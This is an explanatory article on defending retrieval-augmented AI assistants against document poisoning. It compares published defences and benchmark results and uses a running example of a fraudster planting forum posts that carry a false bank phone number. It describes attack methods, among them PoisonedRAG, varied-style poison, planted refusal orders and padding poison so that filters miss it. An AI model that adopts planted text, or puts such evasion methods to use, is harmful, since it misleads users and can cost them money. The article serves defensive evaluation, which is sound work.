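1. A separate encoder reads the question alone and then with each document. Subtracting the first result from each of the others shows how each document shifts the encoder's internal state.
2. The system ignores dimensions that barely change, shrinks unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift. This removes what the documents have in common because they share a topic.
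3. It finds the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. A few extreme points can drag an average a long way, but they have much less effect on this median.
4. It scores each document by how far its direction differs from the median's and from its nearest neighbours', and gives the model at most half of the documents, choosing those that differ least.

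Quan and colleagues prove that the chosen documents are all honest under certain conditions. Fewer than half of the retrieved documents can be corrupt, the honest ones must lie close together, and every corrupt one must lie far enough from all of them. With r corrupt documents out of k, one requirement is:

widest gap between honest documents < (1 − 2r ÷ k) × distance of their centre from zero

For ten documents, the bracketed term is 0.8 with one corrupt document and 0.2 with four, so the honest documents have to agree much more closely as the number of corrupt documents grows. Nobody can check these conditions on a live question without already knowing which documents are honest. The proof also assumes that false claims land far from true ones, which is most of what an operator would want it to prove.

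The experiments are encouraging when there is little poison. With one planted document in ten, RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from an average of 43% to 6% across three models and three question sets. The table gives accuracy with no attack, first without a defence and then with RAGSentinel:

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71%, 69% | 73%, 68% | 82%, 82% |
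| Llama 3.1 8B | 78%, 71% | 76%, 61% | 86%, 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69%, 63% | 71%, 69% | 77%, 74% |

The average loss is 6 points, but Llama loses 14 on MS MARCO and 15 on HotpotQA. One likely reason is that the system discards at least half of the documents even when all of them are legitimate. Subtracting the average may also hurt in that case, because the remaining shifts cancel out and have no shared direction to be compared against.

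With up to two planted documents in ten, ASR stayed below 14%. Once about four of the ten were planted, still a minority, the attack could succeed more often than the system answered correctly. Attackers who knew the method but not the encoder's outputs raised ASR only slightly. Quan and colleagues leave open what happens when the attacker can query the encoder, which matters because anyone can download their default encoder, BGE-M3.

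*PRA-RAG* (2026) also combines numerical representations, which it takes from samples of three retrieved texts. Its default test plants one text among eight, so it too starts with a large majority of legitimate texts.

### Removing one document at a time

The *RAGuard* published in July 2026, unlike Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, judges each document by its effect on the answer. It answers once with all the documents and once more with each one left out, and then scores each document:

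score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in uncertainty

The last term in a document's score counts only if the model becomes more certain without that document. The system removes the highest-scoring document and answers again from the rest. A separate layer trains the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower.

In tests on Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned, leaving documents out cut ASR from 10.1% to zero, while the retriever training alone cut it only to 7.2%. But the attacks were weak even against ordinary dense retrievers, with ASRs of 2.9% to 10.1%, and each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that an attack could affect. The developers did not test the system against PoisonedRAG.

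Two planted documents that agree can defeat the method. If the fraudster has two posts among the five retrieved documents, removing either one leaves the other, so the assistant still gives his number and both posts score close to zero. A help page might then have the highest score, and the system would remove it instead.

The developers propose repeating the test after each removal, but have not measured whether this works. The first round would still have to find one of the two posts. Leaving out two documents at a time would expose such a pair, but would fail if there were a third post. It would take ten extra runs for five documents, or 45 for ten.

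### Varied evidence from one attacker

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, tested an attack that spreads false evidence over several passages with different styles and arguments. The September 2026 study used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five. The table gives ASRs averaged over the three models, for attackers without access to the retriever:

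| Defence | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG, Divide and Doubt | Natural Questions: PoisonedRAG, Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 91% | 90%, 88% |
| TrustRAG | 2%, 29% | 4%, 18% |
| Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard | 6%, 64% | 58%, 81% |
| RobustRAG | 68%, 70% | 50%, 45% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93%, 92% | 92%, 91% |

The variety weakened defences that look for suspicious text the most. TrustRAG removes passages that resemble one another, and these passages didn't. The test may slightly understate how well Cheng and colleagues' filter works, because it retrieved only five passages instead of the 15 in their design, leaving no spares to replace the ones the filter removed.

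RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did about as badly against the older attack as against the new one, because they compare answers, so the wording of the passages hardly matters. On HotpotQA, about 98% of the new attack's planted passages reached the top five. Unpoisoned passages were not in the majority, so the guarantees didn't apply. ReliabilityRAG did no better than no defence, because the largest set of agreeing documents came from the attacker.

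These results are consistent with the theorems, but they show how easily an attacker can exceed the limits the theorems assume when k is small. When Chen and colleagues planted only two passages, a minority of the five, ASR still averaged 53% over nine configurations, one of them undefended. That average combines the voting systems with the rest, so it doesn't show how the voting systems perform within their limits. The study did not include RAGSentinel or the July version of RAGuard.

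### Counting sources instead of documents

Five passages can differ in wording, style and argument and still come from one person. Two documents count as independent votes only if no single attacker or mistake can change what both report. That depends on who can edit them, whether one copies the other, and where each got the fact. The system has to get this information from provenance records.

RobustRAG already lets several passages share a vote, but it groups them by rank. An operator could group them by source instead. This would limit how many votes each source gets, whereas a per-source cap limits how many of its passages enter the context. Grouping by source would also let the model read a source's pages together, which would help with the question about using a replacement card abroad.

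Suppose the bank retrieves five forum posts with the fraudster's number, and three help pages and a branch leaflet with the correct number. If each document gets one vote, the fraudster's number wins five to four. If all unverified forum accounts share one vote and the help pages share another, the correct number wins two to one, provided the branch confirmed it separately. If the leaflet copied the help page, it adds no vote and the result is a tie.

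Even a two-to-one lead isn't safe if any one source might be compromised. By the earlier inequality, the lead must be at least three, such as three sources that agree and none that disagree. The bank is unlikely to have that lead for its own phone number, so it would do better to have the assistant read the number directly from the card team's record.

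## Choosing between prompts and controls

Reading the lost-card number from the card team's record works because the bank knows which record to trust. For most questions, an operator has no such record and must choose among imperfect defences, usually by relying on papers that each tested something different. RAG Security Bench, the poisoning benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is a good place to start because it tested several defences against the same attacks with one model, GPT-4o mini.

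### Five defences under one set-up

Two of the defences work through the prompt, but both do more than warn the model. InstructRAG tells the model to explain how its answer follows from the retrieved passages, to judge from its own knowledge whether they help, and to answer from that knowledge if they are useless or harmful. AstuteRAG has the model write a short text from memory, so the context contains at least one alternative to the planted text. The model then merges this text with the retrieved passages and answers from the merged version.

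The other three are a perplexity filter, RobustRAG's keyword voting, and TrustRAG, which combines a clustering filter with prompts that draw on the model's memory. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then the share of correct answers on Natural Questions:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, template | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Planted order to refuse | Planted text that provokes refusal |
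|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 27% | 89%, 6% | 88%, 4% | 85%, 15% | 87%, 13% |
| InstructRAG | 57%, 39% | 53%, 46% | 62%, 37% | 7%, 79% | 0%, 78% |
| AstuteRAG | 58%, 39% | 59%, 35% | 69%, 23% | 8%, 78% | 1%, 73% |
| Perplexity filter | 60%, 27% | 90%, 6% | 89%, 4% | 85%, 15% | 88%, 12% |
| RobustRAG | 31%, 43% | 25%, 43% | 26%, 46% | 53%, 42% | 11%, 78% |
| TrustRAG | 5%, 68% | 3%, 70% | 4%, 70% | 1%, 75% | 1%, 74% |

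The last two columns show denial-of-service attacks, which succeed when the system refuses to answer. They use a different set of questions. Without an attack, the undefended system answered 99% of these correctly, compared with 82% of the questions used for the other columns.

The prompts were least effective against PoisonedRAG, the attack most papers quote. Averaged over all seven attacks designed to produce a false answer, ASR was 78% with no defence, 50% with InstructRAG, 52% with AstuteRAG, 27% with RobustRAG and 4% with TrustRAG. The defences rank in the same order against both versions of CorruptRAG.

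Under denial-of-service attacks, both prompts nearly eliminated refusals, while RobustRAG still refused 53% of the time when the planted text told it to. The prompts probably worked because such text offers no rival answer and InstructRAG already tells the model what to do when the passages are useless. RobustRAG treats "I don't know" as an abstention, so many abstentions leave it with few votes to count.

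RobustRAG's advantage over the prompts is also smaller in accuracy than in ASR. Against PoisonedRAG, it gave the attacker's answer about half as often as InstructRAG did, but it was right only 4 points more often. In about a quarter of cases, it gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. A bank might accept those failures in exchange for giving out an attacker's phone number less often, but the owner of a trivia app might not accept them for trivia answers.

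TrustRAG's accuracy stays between 68% and 72% across the false-answer attacks. In the PoisonedRAG test, planted passages filled almost all of the five places, so the correct answers must have come mostly from the model's memory, which wouldn't help with private records.

### The price on clean questions

The benchmark has no separate table of defended systems without an attack, but one of its attacks provides a close substitute. Phantom's planted passages almost never reached the top five under the default settings, so the model was reading essentially clean results. The share of correct answers was:

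| Question set | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99% | 98% | 95% | 84% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 97% | 86% | 93% | 85% | 59% |
| MS MARCO | 97% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 69% |
| BoolQ | 99% | 89% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| SQuAD | 99% | 96% | 95% | 73% | 58% |

On average, scores fell by about 5 points with the two prompts, 19 with RobustRAG and 27 with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's developers had found no such loss in their own tests. Zhang and colleagues examined TrustRAG's logs and found that its filter often discarded all the retrieved passages, even when every one was legitimate. On the expanded question sets, it usually removed more than 90% of the legitimate passages. That figure is probably inflated, because the researchers had written the extra passages with a language model and put the question at the front of each, which made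 them look a lot like a PoisonedRAG cluster.

These costs matter because most questions are not under attack. Let a be the share that are. On Natural Questions, with PoisonedRAG as the attack, the change in correct answers per 100 questions compared with no defence is roughly:

- TrustRAG: 41a − 17(1 − a)
- InstructRAG: 12a − 1(1 − a)

InstructRAG and TrustRAG give equally many correct answers when a, the share of questions under attack, is about 36%. Below that, InstructRAG gives more. If 5% of questions are under attack, it gives about 14 more correct answers per 100 questions than TrustRAG, but also about 2.6 more of the attacker's answers. At that rate, TrustRAG is worth using only if one planted answer does more harm than losing five correct ones. These figures are rough because the attacked and clean questions come from different samples, but an operator can redo the calculation with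 its own figures.

### Why another study makes prompts look stronger

Dai and colleagues' prompt study used the same model, retriever and question set, and its checking instructions cut the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack from 91% to 44%. InstructRAG cut it only from 62% to 57%. Readers would rely on prompts or dismiss them depending on which of these papers they read.

The baseline prompts don't explain the difference. Both open with nearly the same instruction to answer from the contexts, and both require a short answer. The benchmark's version also forbids explanations, but such a restrictive baseline should, if anything, leave more room for a better prompt to help. Permission to use parametric knowledge doesn't explain the difference either, because InstructRAG, AstuteRAG and Dai and colleagues' strongest prompt all allow it.

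The choice of model explains part of it. The benchmark's defence table covers only GPT-4o mini, the least responsive of the five models in the prompt study. When the prompt included both checking instructions and didn't demand brevity, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4o mini, but only 17% to 27% on the other four.

Requiring a short answer matters too. When Dai and colleagues kept that requirement, using both checking instructions left GPT-4o mini at 66%, and using either one alone left it at about 80%. A drop from 91% to 80% is not so far from InstructRAG's 5 points. But the benchmark describes InstructRAG's prompt without printing it, so we can only guess whether its answers had to be short.

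The studies also had different starting attack success rates, 91% and 62%. Zhang and colleagues tested one cause of low starting rates by changing the model that wrote the poisoned passages. PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time when GPT-4o mini wrote them and 84% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Weaker poisoned passages could also make a prompt appear less beneficial, since they already fail on the questions that are easiest to defend, but nobody has tested this.

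Two other explanations are conjecture. One is that the two studies may have scored a reply differently when it gave both answers. Dai and colleagues' rule counts such a reply as a successful defence, but the benchmark had GPT-4o mini judge whether the reply matched the attacker's answer. Rescoring one study's replies by the other's rule would settle this.

The other explanation concerns what the model does by default, and it seems to me the most likely of the untested explanations to matter. InstructRAG has the model start from the passages and use memory only if it judges them unhelpful, but a fluent false passage may seem helpful. Dai and colleagues explicitly tell the model to answer with real-world knowledge.

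The questions also differ. Each group drew its own 100, and the benchmark excluded any for which the unattacked system already gave the attacker's answer. TrustRAG and FLARE, which often skips retrieval, got about two-thirds of the benchmark's questions right with little help from the passages, so difficulty alone doesn't explain InstructRAG's 39%. The model often followed the retrieved passages even when it could have answered correctly from memory.

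On public facts, then, a well-made prompt improves GPT-4o mini's results by between 5 and 34 points. Dai and colleagues measured the 34-point gain with the length rule held fixed. Stronger models may gain more. Neither study gives reason to expect such gains on facts the model never learned.

### Five questions to ask before choosing

An operator can settle most of the choice by looking at its own system:

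1. **Can the model know the answer independently?** Ask it a sample of real questions with retrieval switched off. If it gets most of them right, a prompt that lets it overrule the passages will probably help. If it doesn't, the prompt should tell it to decline.
2. **Do bad records carry a usable mark?** Take some past wrong answers and look up the records behind them. If those records were expired, revoked or from an unsuitable source, have the system filter on that field before it searches.
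3. **Does a second look reach clean evidence?** Re-checking is worthwhile if the new search goes to a separately maintained source. As the ToxicBench experiments showed, it achieves little when the same corrupt data comes back.
4. **Who can write to the store?** If strangers can, limit what their documents may answer before spending anything on content filters. If only staff can, approvals and version logs matter more.
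5. **What does a wrongly blocked document cost?** When ten other pages give the same fact, the cost is small. When only one page has it, the system should send a suspicious page to a person instead of dropping it.

The test in the first question assumes that the model's memory is sound. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and Alyakin, 2025) reports that planting even a small amount of false medical claims in a popular training data set could produce harmful models. The paper proposes checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, which stores fixed relationships between medical concepts. According to AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning*, a vendor's blog post about the research, the graph caught over 90% of the misinformation, while prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning were not enough to repair the poisoned models.

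That experiment corrupted training data instead of a knowledge base, so it doesn't show which defences work best for retrieval. It is still relevant to any prompt that tells the model to rely on what it learned in training. Where errors are dangerous, an operator should also compare the answers the model gives with retrieval turned off against a reference that an attacker can't edit.

### An assistant for public facts

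An assistant might answer questions about history and geography from a copy of Wikipedia. The model can already answer many of these questions from its training, anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other articles can usually replace one that is blocked. False statements carry no distinguishing mark, so a simple filter can't identify them.

This is the best case for prompts. The operator should tell the model to check the passages and use its own knowledge, and should let it explain itself before answering. The operator should also add independent coverage of the subjects people ask about most. The benchmark shows how the two work together. On the large expansion of Natural Questions, under the rewritten CorruptRAG attack, the results were:

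| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 74% |
| InstructRAG | 13% | 82% |
| AstuteRAG | 16% | 83% |
| RobustRAG | 7% | 79% |
| TrustRAG | 6% | 71% |

With good coverage, the prompts gave the most correct answers. RobustRAG gave slightly fewer, but it also gave about half as many planted answers. An operator who mainly wants correct answers would choose a prompt. One who is worried about a particular falsehood, such as a false claim about a living person, might give up a few correct answers and choose RobustRAG's voting.

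Recent events are the exception. Last week's election result isn't in the model's training data, and a prompt that favours training data over retrieved documents might make the model reject a true report. For questions about recent events, the operator should restrict retrieval to a list of news sources and tell the model to rely on them.

### An assistant for company policy

A verification prompt probably won't help much when a bank clerk asks whether a payment needs a second approval, because the model never learned the bank's rules and a second search returns the same records. Controls are more practical here because the bank knows who writes its records and can mark superseded policies with a status field. However, if a control blocks the one current policy, the clerk has no policy to work from.

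The operator should focus on the records by letting only approved writers edit them, requiring a second person for changes to limits, and running a validity filter before every search. The revoked-policy experiments showed that such a filter achieves much more than a prompt, provided that the records are marked correctly.

A prompt is still useful, but it should do nearly the opposite of InstructRAG's. It should tell the model to answer only from the policy it is given, cite that policy's version and date, and refer the clerk to a person if no current policy covers the case. Letting the model fall back on memory, as InstructRAG does, would make it more likely to guess the bank's approval limit from what other banks do.

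Clustering and voting are poor choices here, because the few documents that state the rule tend to copy one another.

### A research agent on the open web

An agent that searches the web reads pages by unapproved authors, ranked by a search engine that the operator doesn't control. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results for ordinary-looking questions, or 4.3%, came from content farms or similar sites.

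If an agent reads ten results and the bad ones are spread evenly, the chance of meeting at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.043)^10 ≈ 36%

In practice they probably cluster on obscure subjects, so most questions would be safer than that and some much riskier. A low-quality page also isn't necessarily false. In a separate test of 1,000 health questions, turning on search changed the agent's yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often towards a risky or unproven treatment.

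To measure what happens after exposure, Dong and colleagues then added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the real results of an agent's first search and left any later searches unchanged. Across 300 test cases and 17 models, the highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a simple system that searched the user's exact words. Agents that made better use of their searches were generally more resistant, as were reasoning models. Reminding the model about unreliable sources gave only limited protection.

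The researchers kept only cases in which a baseline agent could be misled, so the attack success rates (ASRs) are high. They also set each threat after the models' training ended, so the models had little knowledge to check the page against. This may be why the reminders had so little effect.

In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025), a separate filter prevented many more high-risk responses than a prompt did. Of 70 high-risk queries to AI search engines, 64 produced high-risk responses with a prompt-based defence, compared with 12 when an agent screened for malicious web addresses. The agent missed 1.3% of malicious addresses but wrongly flagged 34% of benign ones. If 43 of every 1,000 results were malicious, it would remove about 42 of them and about 330 benign ones.

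A web agent can often do without flagged pages because it can use others instead. This is harder on a thinly covered subject, where the flagged pages may be the only ones available. The operator should therefore have the agent search again in different words, count pages that copy one another as a single source, and report clearly when only one source supports a claim.

Irreversible actions need a stricter rule outside the model. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key. An agent that can run code or send money should need approval from a person, or from a check that doesn't read the same page as the agent.

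### Why the gains from layers don't multiply

Each of these cases ends up with more than one defence. Defences tend to catch the same documents, so multiplying the share of harm that each leaves usually underestimates the harm that remains when they are combined. For example, if a filter leaves 36% of the harm and a prompt leaves 46%, multiplying gives about 17%.

Suppose the bank's fraudster attacks 1,000 questions and his posts reach the model in 400 of them. In 300 cases the post is crude, and the model adopts it half the time. In the other 100 it is polished, and the model adopts it 90% of the time. A content filter removes 90% of the crude posts and 20% of the polished ones. A verification prompt cuts adoption to 10% for crude posts and 80% for polished ones.

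| Defence | Crude posts: exposures × adoption | Polished posts: exposures × adoption | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 × 0.5 = 150 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 240 |
| Filter | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 80 × 0.9 = 72 | 87 |
| Prompt | 300 × 0.1 = 30 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 110 |
| Both | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 67 |

Multiplying the separate effects of the filter and the prompt predicts 40 wrong answers, but there are 67. The prompt alone reduces overall adoption to 28%. After the filter has removed most of the crude posts, adoption with the same prompt is 61%, because the remaining posts are mainly ones the prompt can't handle.

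Suppose the operator replaced the filter with a rule about sources that kept out 70% of his posts. Alone, the rule would leave 72 wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the filter. With the prompt, it would leave 33, exactly the number expected from multiplying the two failure rates, because the rule's failures don't depend on how well he writes. An operator should therefore look for a second layer that fails for a different reason, even if another candidate scores better alone.

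The benchmark allows a check on real figures. The medium expansion of Natural Questions cut ASR from 62% to 11% for PoisonedRAG and from 88% to 50% for the rewritten CorruptRAG. Multiplying those reductions by each defence's own gives a prediction for the two together:

| Defence added to the expansion | PoisonedRAG: predicted, measured | CorruptRAG: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | 10%, 15% | 35%, 29% |
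| AstuteRAG | 10%, 1% | 39%, 31% |
| RobustRAG | 6%, 11% | 15%, 8% |
| TrustRAG | 1%, 4% | 2%, 5% |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points may be noise. Still, the predictions erred in both directions. Adding InstructRAG to expansion raised PoisonedRAG's success rate slightly above the 11% seen with expansion alone, although it also raised correct answers from 65% to 82%. RobustRAG did better than predicted against CorruptRAG, presumably because expansion added clean passages whose votes it could count.

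In a small home experiment, checking documents at ingestion reduced successful poisoning attacks far more than hardening the prompt did. In the March 2026 Hacker News discussion *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, aminerj described planting three documents beside five genuine ones to replace a company's true revenue with a false figure. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B. A hardened prompt lowered that to 85%, and a check at ingestion for suspicious clusters of similar documents lowered it to 20%. Combining all five defences tried, including those two, lowered it to 10%.

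The tiny collection favoured the attacker, as aminerj acknowledges. Three documents that arrive together and cite one another are easy for a cluster check to spot, and another commenter objected that genuine documents often repeat themselves too. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence about a large store, where the same check might quarantine routine updates that quote last year's policy.

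## Testing a defence before relying on it

Many published evaluations don't report whether a filter quarantines routine updates, though this is easy to find out by running the filter on some. They also tend to test a few standard attacks on public collections that are nothing like a bank's help pages. The bank therefore has to test a defence on a copy of its own system.

### A test protocol

Suppose the bank is considering a content filter for forum posts. Its staff could test it in eight steps:

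1. Write down what the attacker can do. Here he can publish five forum posts, knows which question customers will ask and knows how the filter works, but he can't edit the help pages.
2. Freeze a copy of the knowledge base, retriever, model and prompts, so that only the defence changes between runs. The copy should split and re-rank documents as the live system does. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks lose much of their effect after those steps, so a simplified copy could exaggerate both the danger and the benefit of the filter.
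3. Collect real questions, including plenty that nobody has attacked. Some should depend on a single page and some on a recent update, because filters often remove both. Set half of the questions aside for step 5.
4. Ask every question with retrieval switched off, to learn what the model would answer from memory.
5. Choose the filter's threshold using clean results for the questions set aside, and don't change it afterwards.
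6. Run the remaining questions four times: with and without the planted posts, and each of those with and without the defence.
7. Log which planted posts the retriever returned and which reached the model. Then record whether the answer was correct, the attacker's, wrong in some other way, or a refusal. This gives exposure and adoption separately.
8. Give the filter's code to a colleague who tries to get past it, and repeat steps 6 and 7 with the colleague's posts.

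The test needs at least 100 questions. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with ten. Three set-ups gave attack success rates (ASRs) of 50%, 50% and 60%, then 40%, 40% and 70% when rerun on the same inputs. With 100 questions, repeated runs differed by at most 2.3 points. Even with 100, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, because a different set of questions would give a different result.

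### What the four runs reveal

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, used the four runs in step 6 to count attacks that a defence stops and attacks that succeed only because of it:

fall in ASR = share of questions fixed − share of questions newly broken

In a test on 100 HotpotQA questions, with Llama 3 8B and about one planted passage per question, an adapted version of TrustRAG fixed 20 questions and broke 20 others, so the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 60%.

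That count treats any answer containing the attacker's text as a successful attack. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers, they found that 16 of the 20 fixes were genuine but only 6 of the 20 failures were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it. They then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. By that measure, TrustRAG, which had appeared useless, cut the ASR from 35% to 11% and was the best of the three defences they compared. The bank should decide before the test how to score a reply that gives the fraudster's number with a warning, since some customers will ring it anyway.

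The automatic judge's verdicts are also incomplete. When judging endorsement, it matched human reviewers on 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a definite verdict, but it gave no definite verdict on another 26. On clean HotpotQA questions, it didn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers as correct or incorrect, so it is unknown how much accuracy ordinary users would lose.

In the same runs, a verification prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made things worse. With about one planted passage per question, it raised judged endorsement from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. With five, it made little difference on HotpotQA and raised the rate slightly on Natural Questions. Dai and colleagues found large improvements from prompts, but they mostly tested bigger models and told them explicitly to use real-world knowledge. An operator should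 therefore test the exact wording on the exact model it plans to use.

### Poison that is too easy to recognise

A filter can also pass a test for the wrong reason. TRIS, for example, caught PoisonedRAG's passages mostly because of the question at the front of each one.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight of them, including the RAG Security Bench and the evaluations of TrustRAG and TRIS, verifiably used poison that contained the target question word for word. Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or a false statement repeated up to ten times. Two used poison constructed in other ways, and the published material for the remaining six wasn't enough to tell how the poison was constructed.

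Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. That count appears to include TrustRAG, which is a little harsh because the TrustRAG paper did report the share of clean passages that its clustering kept.

Kumar and Sahaym then ran several filters on PoisonedRAG's own Natural Questions passages, first with the question in front, as the attack's released code inserts them, and then with only the question deleted. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions. RAGuard in the table is Cheng and colleagues' filter, and RAGDefender is a filter that groups similar passages and removes the most tightly matched ones:

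| Filter | Poison missed: with question, without | Clean blocked: with question, without |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1%, 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG clustering | 0%, 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5%, 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Perplexity threshold | 100%, 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Looks only for the question | 0%, 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

The last row is a crude reference test that checks little more than whether the question appears in the passage. It beat RAGuard on both measures against the original poison, so a good score there doesn't show that a filter can recognise anything beyond the question itself. The two clustering filters lost less because PoisonedRAG still plants five similar passages per question, and that similarity remains detectable after the question is deleted.

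The planted passages in a medical collection were easy to detect by length because they were shorter than nearly all the clean documents. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with scrambled words from clean documents. The miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering stage rose from 0% to 82.7%, probably because the padding made the planted passages less similar to each other. RAGuard still caught every planted passage, since its perplexity test detects scrambled words. When the padding was ordinary medical prose, RAGuard missed 51.9% of the planted passages.

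The most important giveaway varied by collection. For a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained, deleting the question added 42 percentage points to the miss rate on financial documents but only 1 on medical ones. Padding added 98 points on medical documents and 1 on financial ones. A test that removes only one giveaway can therefore miss a filter's reliance on another.

Kumar and Sahaym propose two measures that an operator can use to check its test poison before running any filter. The first is the share of planted passages that contain the question word for word, and the second is the share whose length falls within the middle 90% of clean document lengths. If the first is near 100% or the second is near zero, a high detection rate is weak evidence that the filter works.

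The two numbers can serve as a warning about a test set, but they can't be used to predict how a particular filter will do. They pointed in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter. The study covers only four collections, of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, with 40 test questions per condition. Kumar and Sahaym wrote the poison for three of the collections themselves, following published templates.

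They also re-implemented the published filters, which can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, their version of a filter called DRS blocked 94.5% of clean medical documents, and correcting a mistake reduced that to 3.5%. They ran the released code only for TrustRAG and RAGDefender, so RAGuard's jump from 19.1% to 76.3% was measured with their own version. One would expect an increase from a filter that looks for the point where a question is joined to a false claim, but the size of the increase is less certain.

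Running the released TrustRAG code revealed another problem. With the question in place, all five retrieved passages were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84. Its 99% removal rate is weak evidence that the filter works well, because on most questions it had no clean passages to keep.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Many filters give each document a suspicion score and block those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise such a filter by its AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned document scores above a random clean one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 1 means every poisoned document scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

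Suppose the bank's filter blocks any post scoring above 0.5, and staff test it on five clean posts and four planted ones. The fraudster then pads his posts to a normal length:

| | Clean scores | Planted scores | AUROC | Planted posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before padding | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 20 of 20 pairs = 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| After padding | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 19 of 20 pairs = 0.95 | 4 of 4 |

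After padding, the planted posts still score higher than the clean ones in every pairing but one, but all the planted posts score below the 0.5 threshold and are not blocked. Lowering the threshold to 0.17 would catch three of the four without blocking a clean post.

Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had a similar problem on the padded medical passages. Its AUROC was 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its normal threshold. With a threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

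An operator can set that kind of threshold without poisoned examples by scoring clean documents and choosing the value that 95% of them fall below. These clean documents have to be different from those in the final test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, chose thresholds on its test data and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Allowing fewer false alarms can also mean missing many more attacks. In *PromptShield* (2025), a detector called PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks when it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, but only 12.8% when false alarms were reduced to 1%.

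Sometimes the detector's ranking fails too, and then no threshold helps. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for contrasts among the retrieval scores of the top five passages. They set the thresholds on 500 clean questions, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. On HotpotQA, with about one planted passage per question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the answer contained the attacker's text. With five planted passages per question, all five places were filled and there was no contrast to detect. Neither detector caught any of the 96 such cases, and their AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. The bank's test should therefore include questions with one planted post, several, and enough to fill every place.

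### Why most blocked documents may be clean

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but a question that retrieves ten clean documents gives the filter ten chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of losing at least one document is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 40%

Real mistakes tend to come together, especially with clustering filters, so fewer questions lose a document but those that do may lose several.

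Long documents can create the same problem for a filter that scans them in pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that reads a 2,000-word document in 402 overlapping windows and flags the document if any window looks suspicious. If each window had a 1% false-positive rate and errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag a harmless document of that length 98% of the time.

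As the estimate for RAGuard showed, most alarms are false when poison is rare. In general:

share of blocked documents that are poisoned = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned, m is the miss rate and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is poisoned, and the filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly blocks 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 documents, it blocks 90 poisoned ones and 4,995 clean ones, so under 2% of the documents it blocks are poisoned.

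Test sets usually contain a far higher share of poison than a system meets in use, so a detector's alarms look more reliable in testing than they will be in use. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), about 89% of one detector's alarms were correct when a tenth of the inputs were attacks. At the same error rates, only 7% would be correct if 1 input in 1,000 were an attack.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for even half of the bank's blocked documents to be poisoned. If a filter raises no false alarms on n independent clean documents, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is low enough, staff would therefore need to test about 3,300 clean documents without a false alarm. A filter with a higher rate can still be useful if blocking a clean document does little harm.

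### False-positive rates and running times compared

Kumar and Sahaym measured false-positive rates and running times on one ordinary processor, without a graphics card. The rates are averages over their four collections:

| Filter | Clean documents blocked | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.3% | 0.50 s |
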